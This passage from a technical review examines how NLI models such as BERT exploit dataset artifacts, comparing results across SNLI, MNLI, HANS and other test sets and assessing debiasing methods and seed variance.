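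An easier check is to remove the premise. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all trained on full MNLI pairs, scored between 35% and 36% without premises, about the same as the majority baseline. The paper takes this as proof that the models had learned to relate the two sentences. But the models never saw a missing premise in training, so their answers may only show how they handle unfamiliar input. Elazar and colleagues reject this kind of check for that reason. In their own test, which keeps the input looking normal, BERT-base failed to change its answer in about a quarter of cases.

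Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested how much models rely on give-away words and phrases, without changing any sentences. They selected test examples in which these clues all pointed to the right label, and others in which they all pointed to a wrong one. BERT trained on SNLI scored 98.2% on the first group and 71.2% on the second. BERT trained on MNLI scored 95.2% and 75.0%.

A rough estimate from these results suggests that lost clues in the hypotheses account for less than half of BERT's 14.9-point drop from SNLI to MNLI. In the simple model of the drop, the 27-point difference between the two groups of SNLI examples is the share of items that BERT judges by the artifact. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI is right about 69% of the time on SNLI and 45% on MNLI, a loss of 24 points. Losing 24 points on 27% of the items would lower BERT's accuracy by about 6.5 points. The 27% is probably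 too high for the whole test set, because it comes from examples with especially strong clues, and examples that go against a clue may be harder anyway. The estimate also leaves out artifacts that involve both sentences.

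## One training corpus, fourteen test sets and the effect of debiasing

A second corpus may share artifacts with the first, as MNLI does with SNLI. Testing on many corpora might get round this, because few artifacts should hold in all of them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained nine neural networks on SNLI and tested each on fourteen other sets. The sets fall into three groups by how their makers produced them:

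- People wrote the hypotheses to fit a label in MNLI's matched and mismatched sets.
- People judged ready-made pairs in SICK, JOCI, SciTail (science questions and web sentences), MPE (several premises per hypothesis), Add-1 (the hypothesis adds one adjective to the premise), CB (from a collection called the CommitmentBank) and a small diagnostic set covering various points of language.
- Researchers converted data made for other purposes into DPR and WNLI (what a pronoun refers to), SPR (word roles), FN+ (from FrameNet+, a lexical database) and RTE (from older entailment challenges).

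Seven of the sets use SNLI's three labels. Six have only entailment and not-entailment, so for these Zhang and colleagues added a model's probabilities for neutral and contradiction. SciTail has only entailment and neutral, so they dropped the probability of contradiction and rescaled the other two. Adding probabilities can change the prediction. If a model assigns 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, the model's prediction is "entailment" on MNLI but "not entailment" on RTE.

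A model's final score is the unweighted average of its fourteen accuracies, so CB's 153 test pairs count as much as SPR's 144,607. BERT fell from 90.6% on SNLI to an average of 62.2%, and ESIM from 87.5% to 56.0%. A hypothesis-only classifier fell from 66.9% to 45.8%, slightly below the 47.1% that Zhang and colleagues give as the majority baseline. They concluded that the benchmark had reduced the accuracy that models gain from SNLI's artifacts.

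They also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 19 hand-made features. These all compare the two sentences, for example by their shared word sequences, their lengths or the distance between their average word vectors. The random forest scored 54.0% on SNLI and 53.2% on the other sets, where it beat three of the nine networks.

### What the average hides

The scores on the separate sets support a less clear-cut conclusion. All figures are percentages, and the third column gives the frequency of the most common label in each set.

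| Test set | Labels | Commonest label | Hypothesis-only | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 3 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 73.7 |
| MNLI mismatched | 3 | 35.2 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 73.9 |
| SICK | 3 | 56.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| JOCI | 3 | 57.6 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
| MPE | 3 | 41.5 | 35.9 | 44.5 | 65.8 |
| Diagnostic | 3 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| CB | 3 | 48.0 | 19.0 | 48.5 | 62.3 |
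| SciTail | 2 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Add-1 | 2 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| DPR | 2 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
| SPR | 2 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 64.4 | 59.6 |
| FN+ | 2 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| RTE | 2 | 50.4 | 49.1 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| WNLI | 2 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 51.9 |
| Average | | 52.6 | 45.8 | 53.2 | 62.2 |

The true majority baseline is 52.6%, not 47.1%. The lower figure seems to come from answering "neutral" or "not entailment" on every set, since it includes a score of 5.9% on CB, where nearly half the pairs are contradictions. ESIM beats the higher baseline by only 3.4 points and BERT by 9.6.

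The benchmark also still contains some of SNLI's artifacts. The hypothesis-only classifier beats always predicting the most common label by about 9 points on both MNLI sets, as expected given the artifacts that SNLI and MNLI share. On CB it scores 19.0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so SNLI's clues seem to be misleading there, although CB is very small. A model that relies on these clues would gain on MNLI and lose on CB, and neither effect would be visible in the average.

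Averaging two-label and three-label sets together causes another problem, which is visible when each kind has its own average. InferSent, in the table below, is a recurrent network that encodes the two sentences separately.

| Test sets | Commonest label | Random forest | InferSent | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with three labels | 45.0 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 |
| Seven with two labels | 60.1 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 62.6 |

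The random forest's steady average is therefore misleading. It loses almost 10 points on the three-label sets and makes up for them on the two-label sets, where guessing is easier. InferSent is 6 points better than the random forest on the three-label sets. It falls behind on the two-label sets, most of all on SPR, where it scores 43.8% and a classifier that always answered "not entailment" would score 65.2%. These results weaken Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of the random forest's narrow overall lead over networks such as InferSent, which they took to mean that the networks had learned patterns specific to SNLI.

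Five of the two-label sets (Add-1, DPR, SPR, FN+ and WNLI) hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. On these sets, BERT scores at most 2 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and on three of them it scores lower. On SciTail, the random forest beats BERT by 6 points, although the forest's features measure little more than sentence similarity, so a surface clue can evidently transfer well.

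Zhang and colleagues set aside part of each target as validation data and used it to decide when to stop training, so the targets were not entirely unseen. The models were not trained on these examples, but the choice favours whichever stage of training gives the best results on the targets. It also changes the SNLI score from which the drop is measured. HBMP, for instance, scored 84.2% on SNLI under this rule, compared with 86.6% in its published results.

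### Debiasing as an intervention

Adding more test sets cannot show whether accuracy drops because of shortcuts or because the text is unfamiliar, since both change whenever the corpus changes. Debiasing can help separate these causes by discouraging the model from using a known artifact, without changing the architecture or either corpus. If accuracy on the target corpus then rises, the shortcut probably caused part of the drop.

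A network that adds up evidence benefits from a clue on any corpus where the clue makes the right label more likely. Debiasing that stops the network from using the clue should therefore lower accuracy on those corpora and raise it on corpora where the clue favors the wrong label. A method that merely damages training should lower accuracy on both kinds of corpus.

Most debiasing methods for NLI start from a hypothesis-only classifier and use it in one of three ways.

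**An adversary.** Belinkov and colleagues began with the idea of training a model to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, a task that give-away words cannot solve. Predicting whole sentences is too hard, but Bayes' rule turns the goal into something more manageable:

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

Here P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label. They treat the middle term as a constant. What remains is to make the label easy to predict from both sentences and hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Training goes as follows:

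1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the main classifier predicts the label from both vectors.
2. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone.
3. Normally the adversary's error signal would adjust the encoder so that the adversary did better. The method reverses the sign of this signal before it reaches the encoder, which therefore learns to produce hypothesis vectors that reveal less about the label.

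The adversarial penalty that solved the toy letter task has two settings, which control how strongly the adversary learns and how strongly it affects the encoder.

In residual fitting, He and colleagues first train a biased classifier, for example on hypotheses alone, and then freeze it. They multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability, rescale the products to sum to one, and train the main model so that this combined prediction is right. At test time they discard the biased classifier. Other researchers call the same method product of experts.

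Suppose the biased classifier is given "Nobody is outside" and assigns contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model assigns each label a third, the combined probabilities are also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Training raises the right label's score in proportion to one minus that label's combined probability. This difference is 0.1 if the right label is contradiction, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, and 0.95 if it is entailment. The main model therefore learns little from examples where the clue predicts the right label and a lot from those where it predicts a wrong one. When the biased classifier assigns all labels the same probability, training is the same as usual.

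He et al. expected some loss of in-distribution accuracy because the method targets data in which the artifact no longer holds and makes little use of many training examples. The choice of biased classifier also matters. One that uses only an unordered bag of words from each sentence scored 81.2% on SNLI, and much of that accuracy must reflect real information about meaning.

In a 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues weighted each training example by 1/P(y | h), where P(y | h) is the probability of its label given only its hypothesis. Suppose 100 similar hypotheses include 90 contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral pairs. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the others 1/0.05, so every label has a total weight of 100 and the hypothesis no longer predicts the label.

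To estimate the probabilities, they split the training data into ten parts and had BERT label each part after training on the hypotheses of the other nine. Small errors in these estimates can matter enormously. An example whose label seems to have a probability of 0.001 would count a thousand times, even if the label were simply a mistake. They therefore used

w = 1 / [(1 − ε)·P(y | h) + ε]

where a larger ε makes the weights more equal. With ε = 0.1, an estimate of 0.05 gives a weight of 6.9 instead of 20.

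### Gains that end at the majority baseline

Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI with the adversary and tested it on twelve target sets. It did better than a model with standard training on nine of them, but eight of the nine gains were below 2 points. The gain was 6.5 points on the ninth, SPR, whose artifacts are especially unlike SNLI's. On the two MNLI sets, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points. With a stronger adversary, the gain on SICK grew from 1.8 to almost 11 points, while the gains on MNLI shrank to 0.3 and 0.6. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the gains on MNLI were small because its artifacts resemble SNLI's.

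This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the adversary removed shortcuts, but each target's result comes from the best of 36 settings, chosen on that target's own development data. The weakest settings barely differ from standard training, so choosing this way makes a small gain likely even if the method does nothing useful. Accuracy also fell by 1.75 points on SNLI's hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. This fits poorly with the removal of shortcuts, because these examples have the same kind of text and labelling convention as the training data and should have been the first to benefit.

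The second method replaces some premises with random ones and penalises the encoder if the label is still predictable. It helped on only five targets, but by much more than the first method did. The table compares its accuracies with the share of the most common label in the fourteen-set benchmark, which may split the data slightly differently. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Standard training | Random premises | Commonest label |
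|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Add-1 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| SPR | 52.5 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Diagnostic | 38.5 | 43.2 | 41.7 |

All five scores are within 1.5 points of what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The model chosen for Add-1 scored about 34.6% on SNLI, which is also the majority baseline. It had probably stopped doing the task, so its 17-point gain is not evidence about shortcuts.

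Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested whether an adversary removes the information it is meant to remove. After training, they froze the encoder and trained new hypothesis-only classifiers on its vectors. The best of these reached 66% accuracy without an adversary, 62% with one adversary and 53% with twenty. Training against one adversary had mostly hidden the clues from that particular classifier. The type of classifier also matters. After training against ten linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier still reached 66%, the same as a linear one without debiasing.

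One adversary raised average accuracy over SNLI and twelve target sets by 1.6 points, an ensemble of adversaries by 2.5 and a product-of-experts method by 1.2. Stacey and colleagues argue that better transfer counts as a success of debiasing only if the bias in the vectors also shrinks, and their ensemble meets this condition. But four fifths of its total gain came from SPR and FN+. On these two-label sets the standard model had scored 30% and 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the improved model still scored lower than always choosing the most common label would. The gain on the other eleven sets averaged 0.6 points, and MNLI hardly changed (+0.8 matched, −0.1 mismatched). The ensemble's result on SNLI's hard examples is more convincing, with a gain of about 1.6 points over ten training runs, more than chance would explain.

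Gains of this size are also small compared with the differences between implementations. Belinkov and colleagues, Stacey and colleagues and the fourteen-set benchmark all report results for InferSent trained on SNLI in the standard way. Their models scored 25.6%, 50.6% and 54.0% on SICK, and 52.5%, 30.4% and 43.8% on SPR, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues applied five debiasing methods to the same BiLSTM for the fourteen-set benchmark. Learned-Mixin is a version of residual fitting that adjusts the weight given to the biased classifier on each example. Its second form adds a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. Accuracies are in percent.

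| Training | SNLI | Average of 14 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| Adversary | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| Residual fitting | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Weighting | 75.4 | 49.9 |

Every debiasing method raised average accuracy on the target sets, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that debiasing helps models generalise to the real world. Residual fitting did best, gaining 3.3 points on the targets but losing 8.3 on SNLI. However, its average target accuracy of 52.7% is within a tenth of a point of what a model would get by always giving each set's most common label.

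Some of the gain could arise because a model trained alongside a biased classifier may make less confident predictions when used alone. If its three probabilities are nearly equal, adding those for neutral and contradiction makes the prediction "not entailment", which is the more common label in Add-1, SPR and FN+. Zhang and colleagues published only averages for the debiased models, so readers cannot tell whether the gains came from these sets or from sets where SNLI's clues lead to wrong answers.

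### When debiasing lowers transfer

The 2019 weighting experiment is more informative because it gives separate results for each target and includes targets that share the training corpus's artifacts as well as targets where those artifacts mislead. SNLI and MNLI share artifacts, while MNLI's clues are slightly misleading on JOCI. Zhang and colleagues used DIIN, a network that compares the two sentences word by word. The table gives its accuracy in percent with standard training and with weights smoothed by ε = 0.1. The easy and hard examples come from the training corpus's own test set.

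| Tested on | MNLI-trained, standard | MNLI-trained, weighted | SNLI-trained, standard | SNLI-trained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 76.2 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| SNLI | 68.5 | 64.2 | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| JOCI | 41.2 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| SICK | 56.7 | 58.4 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Easy examples | 84.9 | 76.3 | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| Hard examples | 66.2 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

Weighting raised the MNLI-trained network's score on JOCI by 7.6 points and lowered its score on SNLI by 4.3. This pattern is expected if the standard network used MNLI's clues on both test sets, and they hurt it on JOCI but helped it on SNLI. If so, up to about 4 points of its 68.5% on SNLI came from artifacts that SNLI shares with MNLI, although they appeared as successful generalisation in the ordinary transfer test.

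Weighting might also have lowered the score on SNLI by making training worse, because a few heavily weighted examples, some of which will be mislabelled, then have a large influence. This happened with little or no smoothing. At ε = 0, the accuracy of the network trained on MNLI fell to 52.1% on SNLI and from 66.2% to 56.8% on MNLI's hard examples. The clues don't help on hard examples, so a loss there means the network had become worse at the task itself.

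At ε = 0.1, the results suggest that debiasing did not simply make the networks worse at NLI. The MNLI-trained network lost 8.6 points on easy examples and almost nothing on hard ones. The SNLI-trained network lost 4.2 points on MNLI but gained 2.2 on hard examples, which would be unlikely if it had only become worse at NLI.

The slight rise in accuracy on SICK is harder to explain, because clues from SNLI and MNLI also work there to some extent, so accuracy should have fallen. Zhang and colleagues think that weighting made the networks learn more about meaning, and that on SICK this outweighed the loss of clues. But more than half the pairs in both SICK and JOCI are neutral, so a network that answered "neutral" more often would improve on both and lose accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. Even without smoothing, which left the MNLI-trained network worse on nearly everything else, it scored 48.3% on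 JOCI. The paper does not report how often each network gave each label, which would help to settle this. Extra neutral answers would not by themselves explain the gain on SNLI's hard examples, unless many of those are neutral too.

Replacing standard training with weighting barely changed the source-baseline drop, which went from 7.7 to 7.4 points for MNLI→SNLI and from 25.0 to 25.8 for SNLI→MNLI. But the difference in accuracy between easy and hard examples shrank from 18.7 to 10.1 points for the MNLI-trained network and from 19.7 to 11.3 for the SNLI-trained one. The drop did not show that the networks relied much less on the clues, because they lost about as much accuracy on the source as on the target.

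### Newer methods and stronger models

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) debiases ELECTRA-small on SNLI. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of answers that agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not that model is right. It therefore also down-weights the examples that the hypothesis-only model confidently gets wrong, which are the best ones for teaching a model to ignore a clue.

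Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the hypothesis-only model was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so the standard model's 49.9% agreement could be lower or higher than a perfect model's. The paper includes no test on a second corpus, so it is unknown whether the change affects transfer.

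Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, did test transfer. Their method, InterpoLL, needs no list of known artifacts. A very small BERT model first learns the task, and the training examples it gets right count as the majority, which shortcuts probably solve. The ones it gets wrong are the minority. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example, the method mixes that example's vector with the vector of a random minority example that has the same label:

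z = (1 − λ)·(majority vector) + λ·(minority vector)

The method draws λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always makes up at least half of the mixture. The mixture still fits the label, but any shortcut in the majority example becomes weaker.

BERT trained on MNLI in this way scored 84.6% on MNLI, compared with 84.9% for standard training. On HANS, a challenge set where sentence pairs with high lexical overlap are often not entailments, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%. The average over MNLI's mismatched set, SNLI and SICK rose much less, from 68.7% to 71.5%. Korakakis and colleagues do not report these three scores separately, so the effect on SNLI alone is unknown. The average is also a limited test of transfer to other corpora because the mismatched set is part of MNLI.

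They also measured how easily a separate classifier could find shortcut features in the models' vectors. For lexical overlap, standard training scored 2.9 and a product-of-experts method 3.9, where a higher score means the feature is easier to find. Most of the older methods they tested improved accuracy on HANS but made shortcuts easier to find. InterpoLL scored 2.7, which is within the margin of error of standard training. A model can evidently stop using a shortcut without losing the information, so the condition Stacey and colleagues set for successful debiasing may be too strict.

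Ravuru and Srivastava ran the most direct test of training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. They debiased BERT and RoBERTa using surface patterns they had found in MNLI, most of which involve lexical overlap or negation. In their product-of-experts training, the biased classifier's only input is which patterns are present. A second version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Accuracies on SNLI are percentages averaged over three training runs.

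| Training on MNLI | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| Product of experts | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Product of experts with extra weighting | 80.0 | 84.4 |

None of these differences is larger than the variation between runs. But the version with extra weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1. BERT's accuracy on HANS varied by more than 4 points between runs, but the gain was much larger. Debiasing had clearly changed how BERT judged the sentences, though the change was not visible in its accuracy on SNLI.

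One possible reason is that overlap and negation usually predict the right label on SNLI too, so a model that relies on them and a model that understands the sentences mostly give the same answers. Another is that the model gained from learning a better rule but lost about as much from ignoring useful clues. Ravuru and Srivastava used a harsher method, erasing the patterns from BERT's internal vectors. Accuracy fell to 62.6% on SNLI, but it also fell by about 15 points on MNLI itself, so the method had evidently erased much of what BERT needs for the task.

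## Models that pass the second corpus and fail a challenge set

Ravuru and Srivastava's debiased BERT did better on the challenge set HANS but not on SNLI. Ordinary BERT trained on MNLI loses only 3.6 points on SNLI, but it gets about 12% of the pairs right on the half of HANS where relying on shared words gives wrong answers.

### Three shortcuts based on repeated words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three shortcuts. Each leads a model to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise.

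| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

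The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is itself a special case of lexical overlap.

For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not. One overlap template produces entailments, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". Another produces non-entailments, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers". Each template produced 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000.

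The design rules out some other reasons for failure. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible, as it could with "The book read the student." Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the template needs. No pair that tests a broad shortcut also fits a narrower one.

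HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50% on each. A model that always followed the shortcuts would score 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the non-entailed pairs.

### BERT's scores on HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including ESIM and BERT, which scored 77% and 84% on MNLI's own test set. The models' accuracies on HANS are also given in percent.

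| Shortcut | ESIM, entailed | ESIM, not entailed | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 98 | 1 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 100 | 2 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 99 | 1 | 98 | 16 |

The other two models, one that ignores word order and one that uses a parse of each sentence, also got nearly all the entailed pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. BERT averages about 55% over all of HANS, which is close to chance, although its answers are far from random.

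These scores are better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy on a second corpus. The entailed and non-entailed pairs have the same vocabulary and similar constructions, so if the sentences were merely difficult, the models should have made errors on both halves. Crowd workers did make errors on both, averaging 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others after McCoy and colleagues excluded about half of the workers for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

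HANS alone cannot rule out that a model answers "entailment" to any odd sentence about doctors and lawyers, rather than relying on word overlap. All HANS hypotheses repeat words from their premises, so both kinds of model would get the same scores.

BERT can make the distinctions that HANS requires. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to MNLI's training set, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. But it had partly learned the templates. In another experiment, the added pairs included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT's accuracy on the entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

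### Why overlap hardly affects accuracy on SNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI's training set for which each shortcut gives the right answer and those for which it gives a wrong one.

| Shortcut | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The overlap counts include the other two. Overlap is a strong sign of entailment in MNLI, and pairs with overlap but no entailment make up only about one in 1,500 of its training examples. A model that got all such pairs wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on a test set with the same proportion of them. Training on these pairs may not stop a model from relying on overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model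 could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues give no counts for SNLI. They expected any corpus collected this way to encourage models to learn the shortcuts, because the pattern did not seem specific to any one MNLI genre. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* also attributes the link between overlap and entailment to how people made the data.

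SNLI contains pairs that expose the shortcut. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on all of SNLI. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label and sorted the results by the share of words in the hypothesis that also appear in the premise. Accuracies are in percent.

| Lexical overlap | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
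|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Over 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| 0% | 61.6 | 95.2 |

In one non-entailed pair with full overlap, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug". BERT gets 13.3% of such pairs right, about the same as on HANS, and RoBERTa gets 17.6%. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI is noisy in these rare groups, so some of the pairs are probably mislabeled entailments and the true figures may be a little higher.

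This makes it unlikely that BERT failed HANS only because the sentences were odd. SNLI's sentences are ordinary captions, and BERT is strongly biased toward "entailment" on them only when the hypothesis repeats every word. With slightly less overlap, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13.3% to 83.0%. HANS therefore tests a narrow part of how a model handles overlap.

When an entailed pair shares no words, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", BERT answers "non-entailment" too often. Rajaee and colleagues treat this as a second shortcut, and the three debiasing methods they tried hardly reduced it. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, because unrelated sentences are easy to recognise as unrelated, while recognising an entailment with no shared words requires more knowledge of word meanings.

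The single accuracy usually reported for MNLI→SNLI hides the overlap shortcut, because overlap mostly predicts the right label in both corpora. Sorting SNLI's examples by overlap reveals the shortcut without any new data, but researchers would have to suspect overlap already to try this.

### The same model trained 100 times

The BERT results on HANS came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the training on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on a random seed.

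Across the 100 runs, accuracy on MNLI's matched development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, every run got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

On HANS, every run did well on the entailed pairs. Accuracies on the non-entailed pairs are in percent, and the indented rows show the five lexical overlap templates.

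| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| – "and" between two nouns | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

In the swapped pairs, a model has to recognise that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". One run got none of these pairs right, and another got two thirds right. The single run in the first study also scored 0% on them, so it would have been a misleading guide to BERT in general. No run did well on passives or on the subsequence pairs, so a favourable seed helps only with some kinds of overlap.

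McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work on the same models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the runs with high and low scores on the overlap pairs lie in separate basins, which are regions of possible weights with low training error. The high-scoring runs used grammatical features, while the low-scoring ones treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

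The better models among these 100 could not have been identified from their MNLI scores. McCoy and colleagues did not test them on SNLI, but a related experiment suggests that SNLI would not have helped much. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models with ten seeds each. BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 points on SNLI, 0.24 on MNLI's matched set and 1.51 on HANS. During training, accuracies on SNLI and MNLI rose and fell together, with a rank correlation above 0.95, but neither was closely related to accuracy on HANS. They trained on both SNLI and MNLI, so this was not a transfer test, and models trained on MNLI alone might vary more on SNLI.

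Part of the spread on HANS comes from how it was made. Let C_i be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if not. With N examples, the variance of accuracy across runs is:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C_i, C_j), where the second sum covers each pair i < j once

The first term is the variance that would remain if the model got each example right or wrong independently of the others. The second term is large when its answers to many examples change together. For BERT on HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure is 1.51. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from groups of similar examples, and Zhou and colleagues found that these groups matched HANS's templates.

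The 100 runs fit this explanation. If answers to the 1,000 swapped pairs varied independently, the standard deviation of accuracy on them could be at most 1.6 points, but it was 17. Whether a run gets most of these pairs right or most of them wrong depends on whether it has learned to tell subject from object. HANS is thus closer to a test with 30 questions than to one with 30,000. The differences between runs are real, but they concern a few grammatical distinctions rather than language understanding in general.

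### OPT and OLMo2 on eight test sets

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) compared several test sets on larger models, using generative language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model learned from only 128 examples of MNLI or SNLI. The prompt contained the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then "Yes or No?", and the model learned to answer "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise.

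They removed the neutral examples so that differences in labelling would matter less. This left two labels and a chance level of 50%, so the scores are not comparable with the three-label results for BERT. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest model in each family, averaged over three runs. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share many words, each labelled as paraphrases or not.

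| Test set | OPT-30B trained on MNLI | OLMo2-32B trained on MNLI | OPT-30B trained on SNLI | OLMo2-32B trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
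| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B trained on MNLI loses only 2.2 points when tested on SNLI, but it scores 59.3% on HANS and does slightly worse than guessing on PAWS. It transfers to SNLI better than OLMo2-32B does, yet scores 18 points lower on PAWS.

The SNLI averages are unreliable. Boglioni and colleagues report a spread of 14.2 points for OPT-30B's score and 24.8 for OLMo2-32B's. If these are standard deviations, OLMo2's average of 81.8% could come from two runs in the mid-nineties and one close to chance. The 5-point difference between the two models on SNLI therefore means little. On PAWS, the spreads are below 3 points.

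### Do good results on one test set predict good results on another?

A model that improves on MNLI during training usually improves elsewhere too, so accuracies on any two other test sets tend to rise together. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether two test sets are related beyond this shared trend. They calculated a partial correlation in four steps:

1. Save the model at many points during training. At each point t, measure its in-distribution accuracy, s(t), and its accuracy on every other test set d, written s_d(t).
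2. For each other test set, fit a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on it from in-distribution accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy. The remainder, or residual, is e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s(t)).
4. Correlate the residuals for two test sets across all the saved points.

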